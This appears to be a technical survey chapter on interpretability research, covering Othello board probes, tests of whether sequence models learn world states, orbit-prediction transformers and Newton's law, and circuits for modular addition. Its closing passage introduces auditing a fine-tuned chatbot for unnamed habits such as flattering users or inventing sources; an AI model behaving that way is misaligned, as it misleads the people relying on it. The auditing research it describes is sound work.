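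Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works if each disc is labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. Working out its colour from ownership and turn is therefore an exclusive-or problem, which no weighted sum can solve. The earlier linear probes had failed because the researchers described the board in different terms from those the network used.

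To test whether the network used this board to choose moves, Li and colleagues gave it a partial game and adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed one square changed. Then they let the network finish its calculation and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every wrong or missing move as an error. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no legal game can produce, where the network could not have relied on memorised games, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

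Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler intervention,

h′ = h + α·d,

where h is an activation, d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the size of the change. Flipping a disc this way reduced the average from 2.72 errors to 0.10.

The represented board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the complete set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network also has simpler rules for the end of the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Altering the represented board still changed the predictions correctly in these positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network probably uses both the board and the simpler rules.

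Several language models, not just one small network, have learned to represent the Othello board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models on Othello and report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board without supervision. The models also learned similar features of the board.

### Testing a model by its continuations

Probes need access to activations, and they depend on how the researcher describes the state. Vafa and colleagues developed tests that need only the model's predictions. The tests apply to any deterministic finite automaton, meaning a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that for any two different states of the simplest such automaton, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other.

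That sequence may be long. Suppose two boards in the disc-dropping game are identical except that one column has three free spaces on the first board and four on the second. The same next moves are legal on both. Only a sequence that drops four discs into that column distinguishes them, so a test of single moves would miss the difference.

The compression test starts with two sequences that lead to the same state. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the model after one sequence, then check whether the model also accepts them after the other. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every token a probability above 1%. A single rejected continuation counts as a failure.

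The distinction test starts with sequences s₁ and s₂ that lead to different states. Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second, and let L(s) be the set of continuations that the model accepts after s. Then

recall = |B ∩ (L(s₁) \ L(s₂))| / |B|,

which is the share of the true differences that the model also makes. Precision is the share of the differences the model makes that are true ones. The program that picks columns at random accepts everything, so its recall is zero.

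Vafa and colleagues tried these tests on transformers that give directions in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence contained a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps whose distances were altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
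|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of points, but in nine cases out of ten it did not treat two ways of reaching the same intersection as equivalent. The random-walk model would have scored 100% on compression if the researchers had checked only single turns.

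They also drew the map that each model's directions implied, adding a false street only when a route could not otherwise be followed. The random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To see whether a few random errors could have caused this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate and redrew the map, which then looked much more like Manhattan.

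Some of the low recall scores may overstate the problem. A model trained on shortest routes can correctly give a legal but roundabout turn a probability below 1%, and the test counts that turn as rejected. A test with detours avoids this difficulty because any legal route to the destination counts as a success. When the researchers replaced 1% of the model's chosen turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the shortest-route model's success rate fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. The random-walk model was almost unaffected in both cases.

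Two of the Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained scored very differently on the same tests. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, and 0.99 and 1.00 on distinction. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and 0.65 and 0.27 on distinction. Yet its top prediction was legal about 95% of the time, and a probe with a hidden layer could read over 90% of the squares from its activations. When the researchers replaced 10% of the championship network's moves with random legal ones, it completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the other network.

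### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use further training to test a pretrained model's inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well. A model that has learned the states should prefer functions that depend on the state, so after learning a label for one sequence, it should give the same label to other sequences that lead to the same state.

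For a world with a finite number of states, the procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a mapping φ from inputs to states.
2. Assign each state a random label, 0 or 1, and build a small dataset of inputs with the labels of their states. Repeat this with new random labels to get many datasets. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on each dataset.
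4. Have every copy predict labels for the same held-out inputs.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs that share a state, and for pairs that do not.

Two scores summarise the comparison. The inductive bias towards respecting state is

R-IB = E[ 1(m_D(xᵢ) = m_D(xⱼ)) | φ(xᵢ) = φ(xⱼ) ],

and the inductive bias towards distinguishing state is

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m_D(xᵢ) = m_D(xⱼ)) | φ(xᵢ) ≠ φ(xⱼ) ].

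Here m_D is the copy fine-tuned on dataset D, 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures how often inputs in the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB measures how often inputs in different states get different predictions.

Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line with two positions. R is a step right, L is a step left, and S is no move. The sequences SS and RL end at position 1, and SR and RS end at position 2. Model A extrapolates based on the walker's final position, and model B based on the first move.

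| Labels of positions 1 and 2 | Model A on SS, RL, SR, RS | Model B on SS, RL, SR, RS |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Model A always gives SS and RL the same label, and SR and RS the same label, so its R-IB is 1. Its D-IB is 0.5, the score of a perfect model, because two random labels differ half the time. Model B gives sequences that end at the same position the same label in only two of the four datasets, so its R-IB is 0.5. It gives sequences that end at different positions different labels in only 4 of 16 comparisons, so its D-IB is 0.25.

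Both scores are necessary. A model that always predicts 0 has a perfect R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0. A model that guesses at random has the same D-IB as model A, and only its R-IB of 0.5 distinguishes the two. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

When outputs are continuous, exact agreement is too strict, so the test measures how close the fine-tuned copies' predictions for two inputs are across datasets. It compares this with the same measurement for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as its input. If the pretrained model extrapolates from the same state, inputs that get similar predictions from the oracle should also get similar predictions from the fine-tuned copies.

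### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed astronomers to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that acts between any two bodies,

F = G·m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also applies to problems other than planetary orbits.

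Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the planets' coordinates at regular intervals, which gave 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position in each sequence. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

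In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. To run the inductive bias probe, the researchers made 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of this state and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict force. Given the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, it predicted the remaining forces badly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 simulated systems, they described the predicted strength of the force using symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. They ran it on five random samples of the predictions and got five different wrong laws, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r +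 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five left out distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from an oracle that received the true state.

The search finds a different formula for each of the five samples because no short formula describes the fine-tuned network's predictions well. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but all five samples came from the same network, which computes a single function. The differing formulas are still good evidence that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, since the oracle shows that the search can find the law when predictions do follow it.

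They also tested three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data presumably included Newton's law many times. Each model received a planet's positions and 10 of 450 force values, which were not labeled as forces, and had to predict the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and these models are no longer current.

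Fine-tuning may damage what the test is meant to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) repeated the solar system experiment and compared fine-tuning with a probe that left the network's weights unchanged. For the inner planets, the fine-tuned network's force predictions had almost no correlation with the true forces, while the probe's correlation was above 0.85. Elsewhere, the fine-tuned network predicted a force that pushed the planet away from the sun. The paper concludes that the network had learned the correct physics and that fine-tuning destroyed it.

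The result is a serious objection to treating poor predictions after fine-tuning as proof that the information was missing. It does not show that the original network used forces to predict positions, because force depends on position and a probe may be able to compute it from position. The inductive bias probe is still relevant to developers who plan to fine-tune their model, since they need to know what the model will extrapolate afterwards.

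### Boards and legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the inductive bias probe to five kinds of network trained on 20 million Othello games. One was a transformer. The other four, the older RNN and LSTM and the newer Mamba and Mamba-2, update a running summary as they read a sequence. At least 99% of each network's top predictions were legal moves. For comparison, they also fine-tuned networks of the same designs on the probe's small datasets, starting from random weights.

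| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Pretraining made four of the networks more consistent across sequences that lead to the same board, but had no clear effect on the transformer's consistency. Pretraining also made all five worse at telling different boards apart. The untrained RNN's R-IB is so low that its predictions must be close to random guesses. Random guesses also differ between boards, which explains its D-IB of 0.990.

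The scores depend heavily on how many examples each small dataset contains. With 10 examples, the pretrained transformer had an R-IB of 0.862 and a D-IB of 0.363, and with 500 examples it had 0.578 and 0.853. A score therefore means little unless the researcher compares it with an untrained network's score under the same settings. She also has to rule out easy ways of passing. In a random collection of Othello games, two sequences that reach the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could pass by checking whether the sequences contain the same moves. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues used different orderings of the same ten opening moves and tested the positions along the way.

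The researchers suspected that the networks grouped boards by their legal next moves, since a network needs only those to predict the next token. To test this, they calculated D-IB separately for different boards with the same legal moves and for boards with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 on the boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 on the others, and the other four networks showed the same pattern. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned networks to predict the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often had exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

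This supports the hypothesis, but some of the difference may have another cause. Boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common. A network that represented every square correctly might still give such boards similar labels, because it would generalize as if labels changed gradually with the board, even though the random labels in this test do not.

The pretrained networks had learned something useful about the board. After being trained to predict which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without pretraining. Pretraining also helped all five networks on two similar tasks. Pretrained networks with better inductive bias scores tended to do better on these tasks, but five networks are too few to establish a firm relationship.

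These results are compatible with the earlier Othello experiments. Altering the represented board showed that a network used it to choose moves. The inductive bias probe tests whether a network also relies on the board when it learns something new from a few examples, which it might not do even if it uses the board to choose moves.

### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a reply to the orbit experiment, examines why the transformer had not learned Newton's law. The paper starts with how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 narrow bins and treated each bin as a separate token. Every token began with a random list of numbers, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501 and far from bin 10.

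The network had only partly learned the true coordinate. Liu and colleagues looked for the direction in the tokens' learned numbers that best matched it, and got an R² of about 0.86. On the resulting map, a circular orbit became four blurred clouds of points. Such a poor map would make it hard for the network to calculate the distance between two bodies, which Newton's law requires.

The bins were too fine for the amount of data. In a simpler experiment with points moving back and forth along a line, the error in the map followed

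1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^1.33,

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Using fewer bins gives a better map, but each prediction is then less precise.

Liu and colleagues avoided this trade-off by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby points start out with similar inputs. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. When a network predicts many steps ahead, it uses its own predictions as inputs, and small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins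 at every dataset size they tried.

The network still did not learn Newton's law precisely. Its predictions could draw on 100 earlier positions, which is enough to fit an ellipse and continue along it without calculating any force. In Newtonian mechanics, the next position depends approximately on only the last two,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²,

where r(t) is the planet's position at time t, Δt is the time between observations and a(t) is the acceleration that gravity causes. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. In the units of this experiment, a planet at distance 1 has an acceleration of 1, and Δt is 0.2, so the correction is about 0.04.

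Liu and colleagues therefore limited the network's attention to two positions. They used linear probes to look for forces and for the quantities that describe an ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes.

| Positions available to the network | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network represented force almost exactly when it had a context of two positions, and the ellipse almost exactly when it had 100. Intermediate contexts gave intermediate results. The networks with longer contexts also predicted more accurately over many steps, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between these networks by accuracy would pick the one that had learned Kepler's description.

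The task was easier than the original one. There was one planet, the sun stayed fixed at the centre, and the strength of its gravity was the same in every example. Force therefore depended only on the planet's position, and the network did not have to infer any masses. A network that is given only two positions also almost has to calculate something very close to the force. Liu and colleagues did not alter the represented forces to see whether the predictions changed, or run the inductive bias probe on their networks. The short-context network might also fail to apply Newton's law to a new task.

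### What the two papers establish

Together, the papers by Vafa and Liu strongly suggest that a model can predict orbits very well without learning Newton's law. They also suggest that transformers are able to represent forces. The form of the coordinates, the noise in training and the context length all affected what the network represented. The long-context network would fail a test for Newton's law even though it had learned a true description of the orbits.

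Both papers could reach these conclusions because physicists already know the law. Liu and colleagues limited the context to two positions because they knew the form of Newton's equations, and their probes could find only quantities the researchers had thought to look for. The inductive bias probe also needs someone to supply φ. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that this is a limitation for anyone trying to find the exact representation a model uses. A low score is evidence against one proposed structure but does not identify the right one. When the Othello networks scored badly on boards, the researchers had to propose legal moves as the next candidate themselves.

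For most data, nobody can write down the full state, because there is no agreed list of everything that determines a chest X-ray or a paragraph of text. A researcher could still test a partial candidate that she has already thought of. For example, if she suspects that a pneumonia detector relies on which hospital an X-ray came from, she can treat each hospital as a state and give the hospitals random labels. She can then fine-tune copies of the detector and of an untrained network on these labels, and check whether the detector's copies more readily extend the labels to new images by hospital.

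## Checking that an explanation of the model is true

Researchers can sometimes check an explanation of how a network produces its answers against something already known, such as Newton's law. More often, they work out the explanation by inspecting the network and then have to find out whether it is true. False explanations can look convincing, as some saliency maps and feature labels do, so researchers need tests that a false explanation would fail.

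Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran such tests in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, using small transformers trained to add modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so that 100 + 50 is 37. The network reads two numbers and an equals sign. Each number is a token with its own list of 128 values (its embedding), which starts out random, as in the orbit experiment. Four attention heads move information from the two numbers to the equals sign, a layer of 512 hidden units processes it, and the network scores each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs without specifying a method of addition. It first memorised these pairs and, much later in training, began to answer the others almost perfectly.

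### Adding with angles

Adding hours on a 12-hour clock is addition modulo 12. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock.

The network does something similar, but it represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Adding the coordinates of two points does not add their angles. For that, the network needs two identities from trigonometry:

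cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

For 9 and 5, the cosines are 0 and −0.87 and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 and the second gives 0.87 + 0 = 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60°.

To turn this point into an answer, the network scores each candidate c by the cosine of the angle between the sum and c. It can calculate this cosine as a weighted sum of the point's two coordinates. On the clock, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbour 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

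With 113 numbers, the angle of a is w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Each step from one number to the next moves k places around a circle of 113 places. A single frequency separates some answers badly. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 places is almost a full turn. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds up waves of five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), so the score of candidate c is

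α₁·cos(w₁(a + b − c)) + … + α₅·cos(w₅(a + b − c)),

where the α's are the weights of the waves. If they were all 1, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer, 16 places away, would score about 2.6.

The researchers got the idea from a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. When they applied it to the embeddings, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength, and later parts of the network used five of them. It is very unlikely that so few would stand out by chance, but this result doesn't show what the network does with the waves.

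### Predicting, removing and replacing

An explanation should predict something that the researcher didn't use to come up with it. The network's right answers can't show which method it uses, because every correct method of addition predicts them. The formula also predicts the scores of the wrong answers. With only five weights to adjust, it accounted for 95% of the variance across all 113³ (about 1.4 million) scores.

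The explanation also predicts what the hidden layer should contain. If the network uses the first identity, the product of the cosines and the product of the sines should appear there with coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. For frequency 14, Nanda and colleagues found coefficients of 44.6 and −43.6. They checked ten such quantities, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, and the predicted terms accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance in each. Ji and colleagues applied the same principle when they checked their labels on new pictures.

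An explanation can predict well and still describe something that the network computes but doesn't use. To rule this out, researchers intervene on the network by deliberately changing its activations or weights. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero. Performance should fall if the component is as essential as the explanation implies. If the explanation is complete, researchers should also be able to remove everything it leaves out without hurting performance. They can also replace a component with the formula that supposedly describes it.

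Nanda and colleagues measured the results by the loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. A perfect network has a loss of 0, and one that gives every answer the same probability has a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Remove the ten cosine and sine directions from the hidden layer | 5.27 |
| Remove everything except those ten directions | 0.00000012 |
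| Remove all but the five frequencies from the final scores | 0.00000007 |
| Replace 433 hidden units with formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the parts of the formulas that the identities require | 0.00000006 |
| Replace the final scores with the weighted sum of five waves | 0.00000005 |

When the ten directions were removed, the network did worse than guessing. When only those directions were kept, it did slightly better than the unmodified network, so the parts that the explanation ignores seem to be mostly noise. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores also clearly raised the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

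The researchers repeated the main checks on four networks trained from other random seeds. Each network used three or four frequencies, and the set differed from seed to seed. Removing those frequencies raised the loss above 6 in every network, and removing all other frequencies lowered it by 70% or more. The explanation therefore applies to all five networks, as long as it leaves out which frequencies a network will use.

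It is less complete for single units. The researchers replaced the 433 units for which a formula with one frequency accounts for at least 85% of the variance, and left the other 79 unchanged.

### Choosing what to put in a component's place

The choice of value to replace an activation with can reverse a conclusion. Setting the activation to zero can give the network a value that never occurs in normal use, so researchers also use the component's average activation, or its activation on a different input, which is called resampling.

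Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested a small language model on questions about capital cities with two possible answers, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected hidden units to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random ones to zero had almost no effect. The effect was similar for new or reworded questions. However, replacing the 12 units' activations with those from other capital questions hardly changed the answers, which counts against the explanation that the first test suggested, that these units help the model recall capitals. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, varying by about 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. The later layers depend on this nearly constant signal, but there is no sign that it contains information about Paris.

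Activation patching tests more directly what a component represents. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, then repeats one run with a single component's activation copied from the other. If a component of a clock-like network carries the angle of the sum, copying its activation from 9 + 8 into 9 + 5 should change the answer from 2 to 5. Ablating the component would show only that the answer becomes wrong. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, distinguish noising from denoising. Noising copies an activation from a run without the relevant signal into a normal run, to test whether the component is necessary. Denoising copies a normal activation into the run without the signal, to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

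Yavuz used patching on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 units from a one-step question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", made three small models begin their answer with the intermediate step, such as Simba, in 26 of 32 cases. Copying the activations of 12 random units never changed which answer the model preferred. However, copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also greatly weakened the preference for the right answer. Part of the effect therefore came from disrupting the answer, and the units do not simply store "Simba". The comparison with random units would not have revealed this disruption.

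### A second algorithm for the same task

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that another network trained to add modulo a prime number can have circles in its embeddings without using the same algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which gives each token the same weight whatever the input. That algorithm's trigonometric identities require the network to multiply cosines and sines. Constant attention can't do this, but ordinary attention can, because it multiplies what it copies by a weight that depends on the input.

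The network with constant attention averaged the two points instead. On the 12-hour clock, the points for 9 and 5 are (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5). Their midpoint, (−0.43, −0.25), lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, at 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420°, which is 2 o'clock again. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza, which gave the algorithm its name. The algorithm needs absolute values but no products, and two ordinary hidden units can compute an absolute value, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z).

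The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but some pairs come close. The score of candidate c at one frequency is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

and the clock algorithm has only the second factor. The two explanations therefore agree about the right answer but disagree about how strongly the network will prefer it when a and b lie far apart.

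Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing the embeddings to one circle at a time. The clock formula accounted for about 75% of the variance in the scores of the network with constant attention, and the pizza formula for more than 99%. A researcher who had only the clock formula might have accepted the 75% and attributed the rest to noise. The same network answered only 32.8% of pairs correctly with one circle but 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

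When the researchers varied the strength of attention, networks with weak attention usually learned the pizza algorithm and those with strong attention usually learned the clock, though some may have combined the two. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained, and at most 12% of the deeper ones, had embeddings that counted as circular. The threshold was strict, so some of the others may have only just missed it, but some had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not explain. The tests by Nanda and colleagues remain good evidence about the networks they examined but are weak evidence about other networks trained on the same task.

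*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these algorithms are versions of one abstract algorithm, although earlier studies had found large differences. For example, one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. The clock and pizza formulas share the factor cos(w(a + b − c)), so it is reasonable to call them versions of one algorithm. But a researcher who wants to know which input pairs give the least confident outputs still has to find out which version the network uses.

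Networks can also seem to differ because researchers describe them in the wrong terms. Earlier studies of multiplication modulo a prime found that networks used nearly every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this result to a Fourier transform designed for addition. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed base, so multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. With the numbers arranged by exponent, the analysis showed that a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 used only a few frequencies, as in addition, and that its algorithm was the clock applied to exponents. The first linear probes for the Othello board had failed for a similar reason.

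### Many explanations of one network

Zhong and colleagues found different algorithms in different networks, but a single network may also have more than one explanation, which Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or, then listed every circuit (a set of units and connections that links inputs to output). They found 85 circuits that got every answer right with the rest of the network removed.

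They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. An interpretation passes if the values of the earlier gates always determine the value of the next one correctly. In the two-unit network built on the sum of the inputs, h₁ is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. It could be read as "at least one input is on" or "both inputs are on". The second reading fails because h₂ also means "both inputs are on", so the two values together wouldn't show whether exactly one input was on. In the larger network, the 85 circuits had an average of 536 passing interpretations each.

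Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for places in the network where the intermediate steps might occur. To test a place, they changed the intermediate value in the algorithm, made the matching change in the network, and checked that both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

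Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. The explanation of the addition network had to match 1.4 million scores, which is a much harder test. But the problem also occurs outside logic gates. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 passing circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

One pragmatic view is that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that works, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions. This is persuasive as long as the explanations agree on everything she will use them for. If they imply different results for an intervention she has not tried, she has to try it before relying on either.

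Another reply is that many circuits may describe the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using the task of copying a token that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits had different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the performance. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and their method detected the difference.

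*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) disputes that this holds when researchers change the method of analysis. It extracted circuits from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, for the task of working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. It used 15,840 combinations of settings from published software, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how many components took part. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to the early layers, and the next most common (28%) to the late ones. The circuits also hardly agreed in function (Cohen's kappa of 0.015).

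Some of this disagreement arises because the circuits differ in size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, statements about which layers were responsible differed 27% of the time, versus 38% for random circuits. The study also gives equal weight to every published setting, though some may be poor choices. The results are compatible with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who used a single extraction method throughout, because one method may find interchangeable circuits while another finds something else.

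Researchers can reduce the risk of a false explanation by claiming only what their tests support. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 units. Patching the whole group changed the model's preferred answer for 28 two-step questions, and for 17 of them, two subsets with no units in common could each change the answer alone. These results support the claim that the units can change the answer, but not that the answer depends on all 12 or on no other units. The addition network is easier to describe accurately because the claim is about a formula, not exactly which units compute it.

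### From an explanation to a proof

Most of these tests report an average over some set of inputs. For the addition network, a researcher can get a guarantee by running all 12,769 pairs and counting the errors. This proves the network's exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. Testing every input is impossible for a language model, since even ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁴⁷ different prompts.

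An explanation can make a proof shorter. Suppose the addition network followed the formula exactly, with every weight equal to 1. The score of a candidate would depend only on how far it is from the right answer, so 112 comparisons would cover every pair of inputs. The right answer would always score 5 and no other would score more than about 2.6. The real network deviates from the formula, but if the researcher can prove that no score deviates by more than δ, the right answer is certain to win whenever

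5 − δ > 2.6 + δ,

which means whenever δ is less than 1.2.

To prove this without running every pair, she must calculate from the weights how large the deviation could be at each stage, then add these limits together as if every stage deviated by its limit in the same direction. This rarely happens, so the proven limit will usually be much larger than the true deviation. She can tighten it by checking more cases individually, but that makes the proof longer.

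Gross and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers trained to return the largest of several numbers. Checking every input of four numbers between 0 and 63 would take about 16.8 million runs. The explanation is that the network attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. The researchers used this explanation to prove that a particular set of weights gives the right answer on at least a certain share of all inputs. They wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained networks.

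Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy and required more understanding of how the network works. More accurate explanations led to tighter guarantees. A proof is a useful test of an explanation because a wrong explanation can only weaken the guarantee, not make it false. Researchers can compare two explanations by the accuracy each guarantees for a given length of proof.

The networks in that study had one layer, a single attention head and no hidden units after it. Even there, small deviations with no recognisable pattern were a major obstacle, because a short proof has to assume the worst case for each one. The addition network has 79 hidden units that no simple formula describes well. In a deep network, small deviations like these would pass through many layers, and the accuracy a proof could guarantee might fall to zero even if the network almost never made a mistake.

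## Searching for learned behaviour that nobody has named

The researchers who explained the addition network knew what its task was. A developer who has just fine-tuned a chatbot may have no particular habit in mind but want to know whether it has picked up any she would object to, such as flattering users or inventing sources on one subject only. She could test for either of these once she had thought of it, but she can't write a test for every possible habit. An audit is a search for behaviour that the searchers have not specified in advance.

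### Why researchers plant the behaviour

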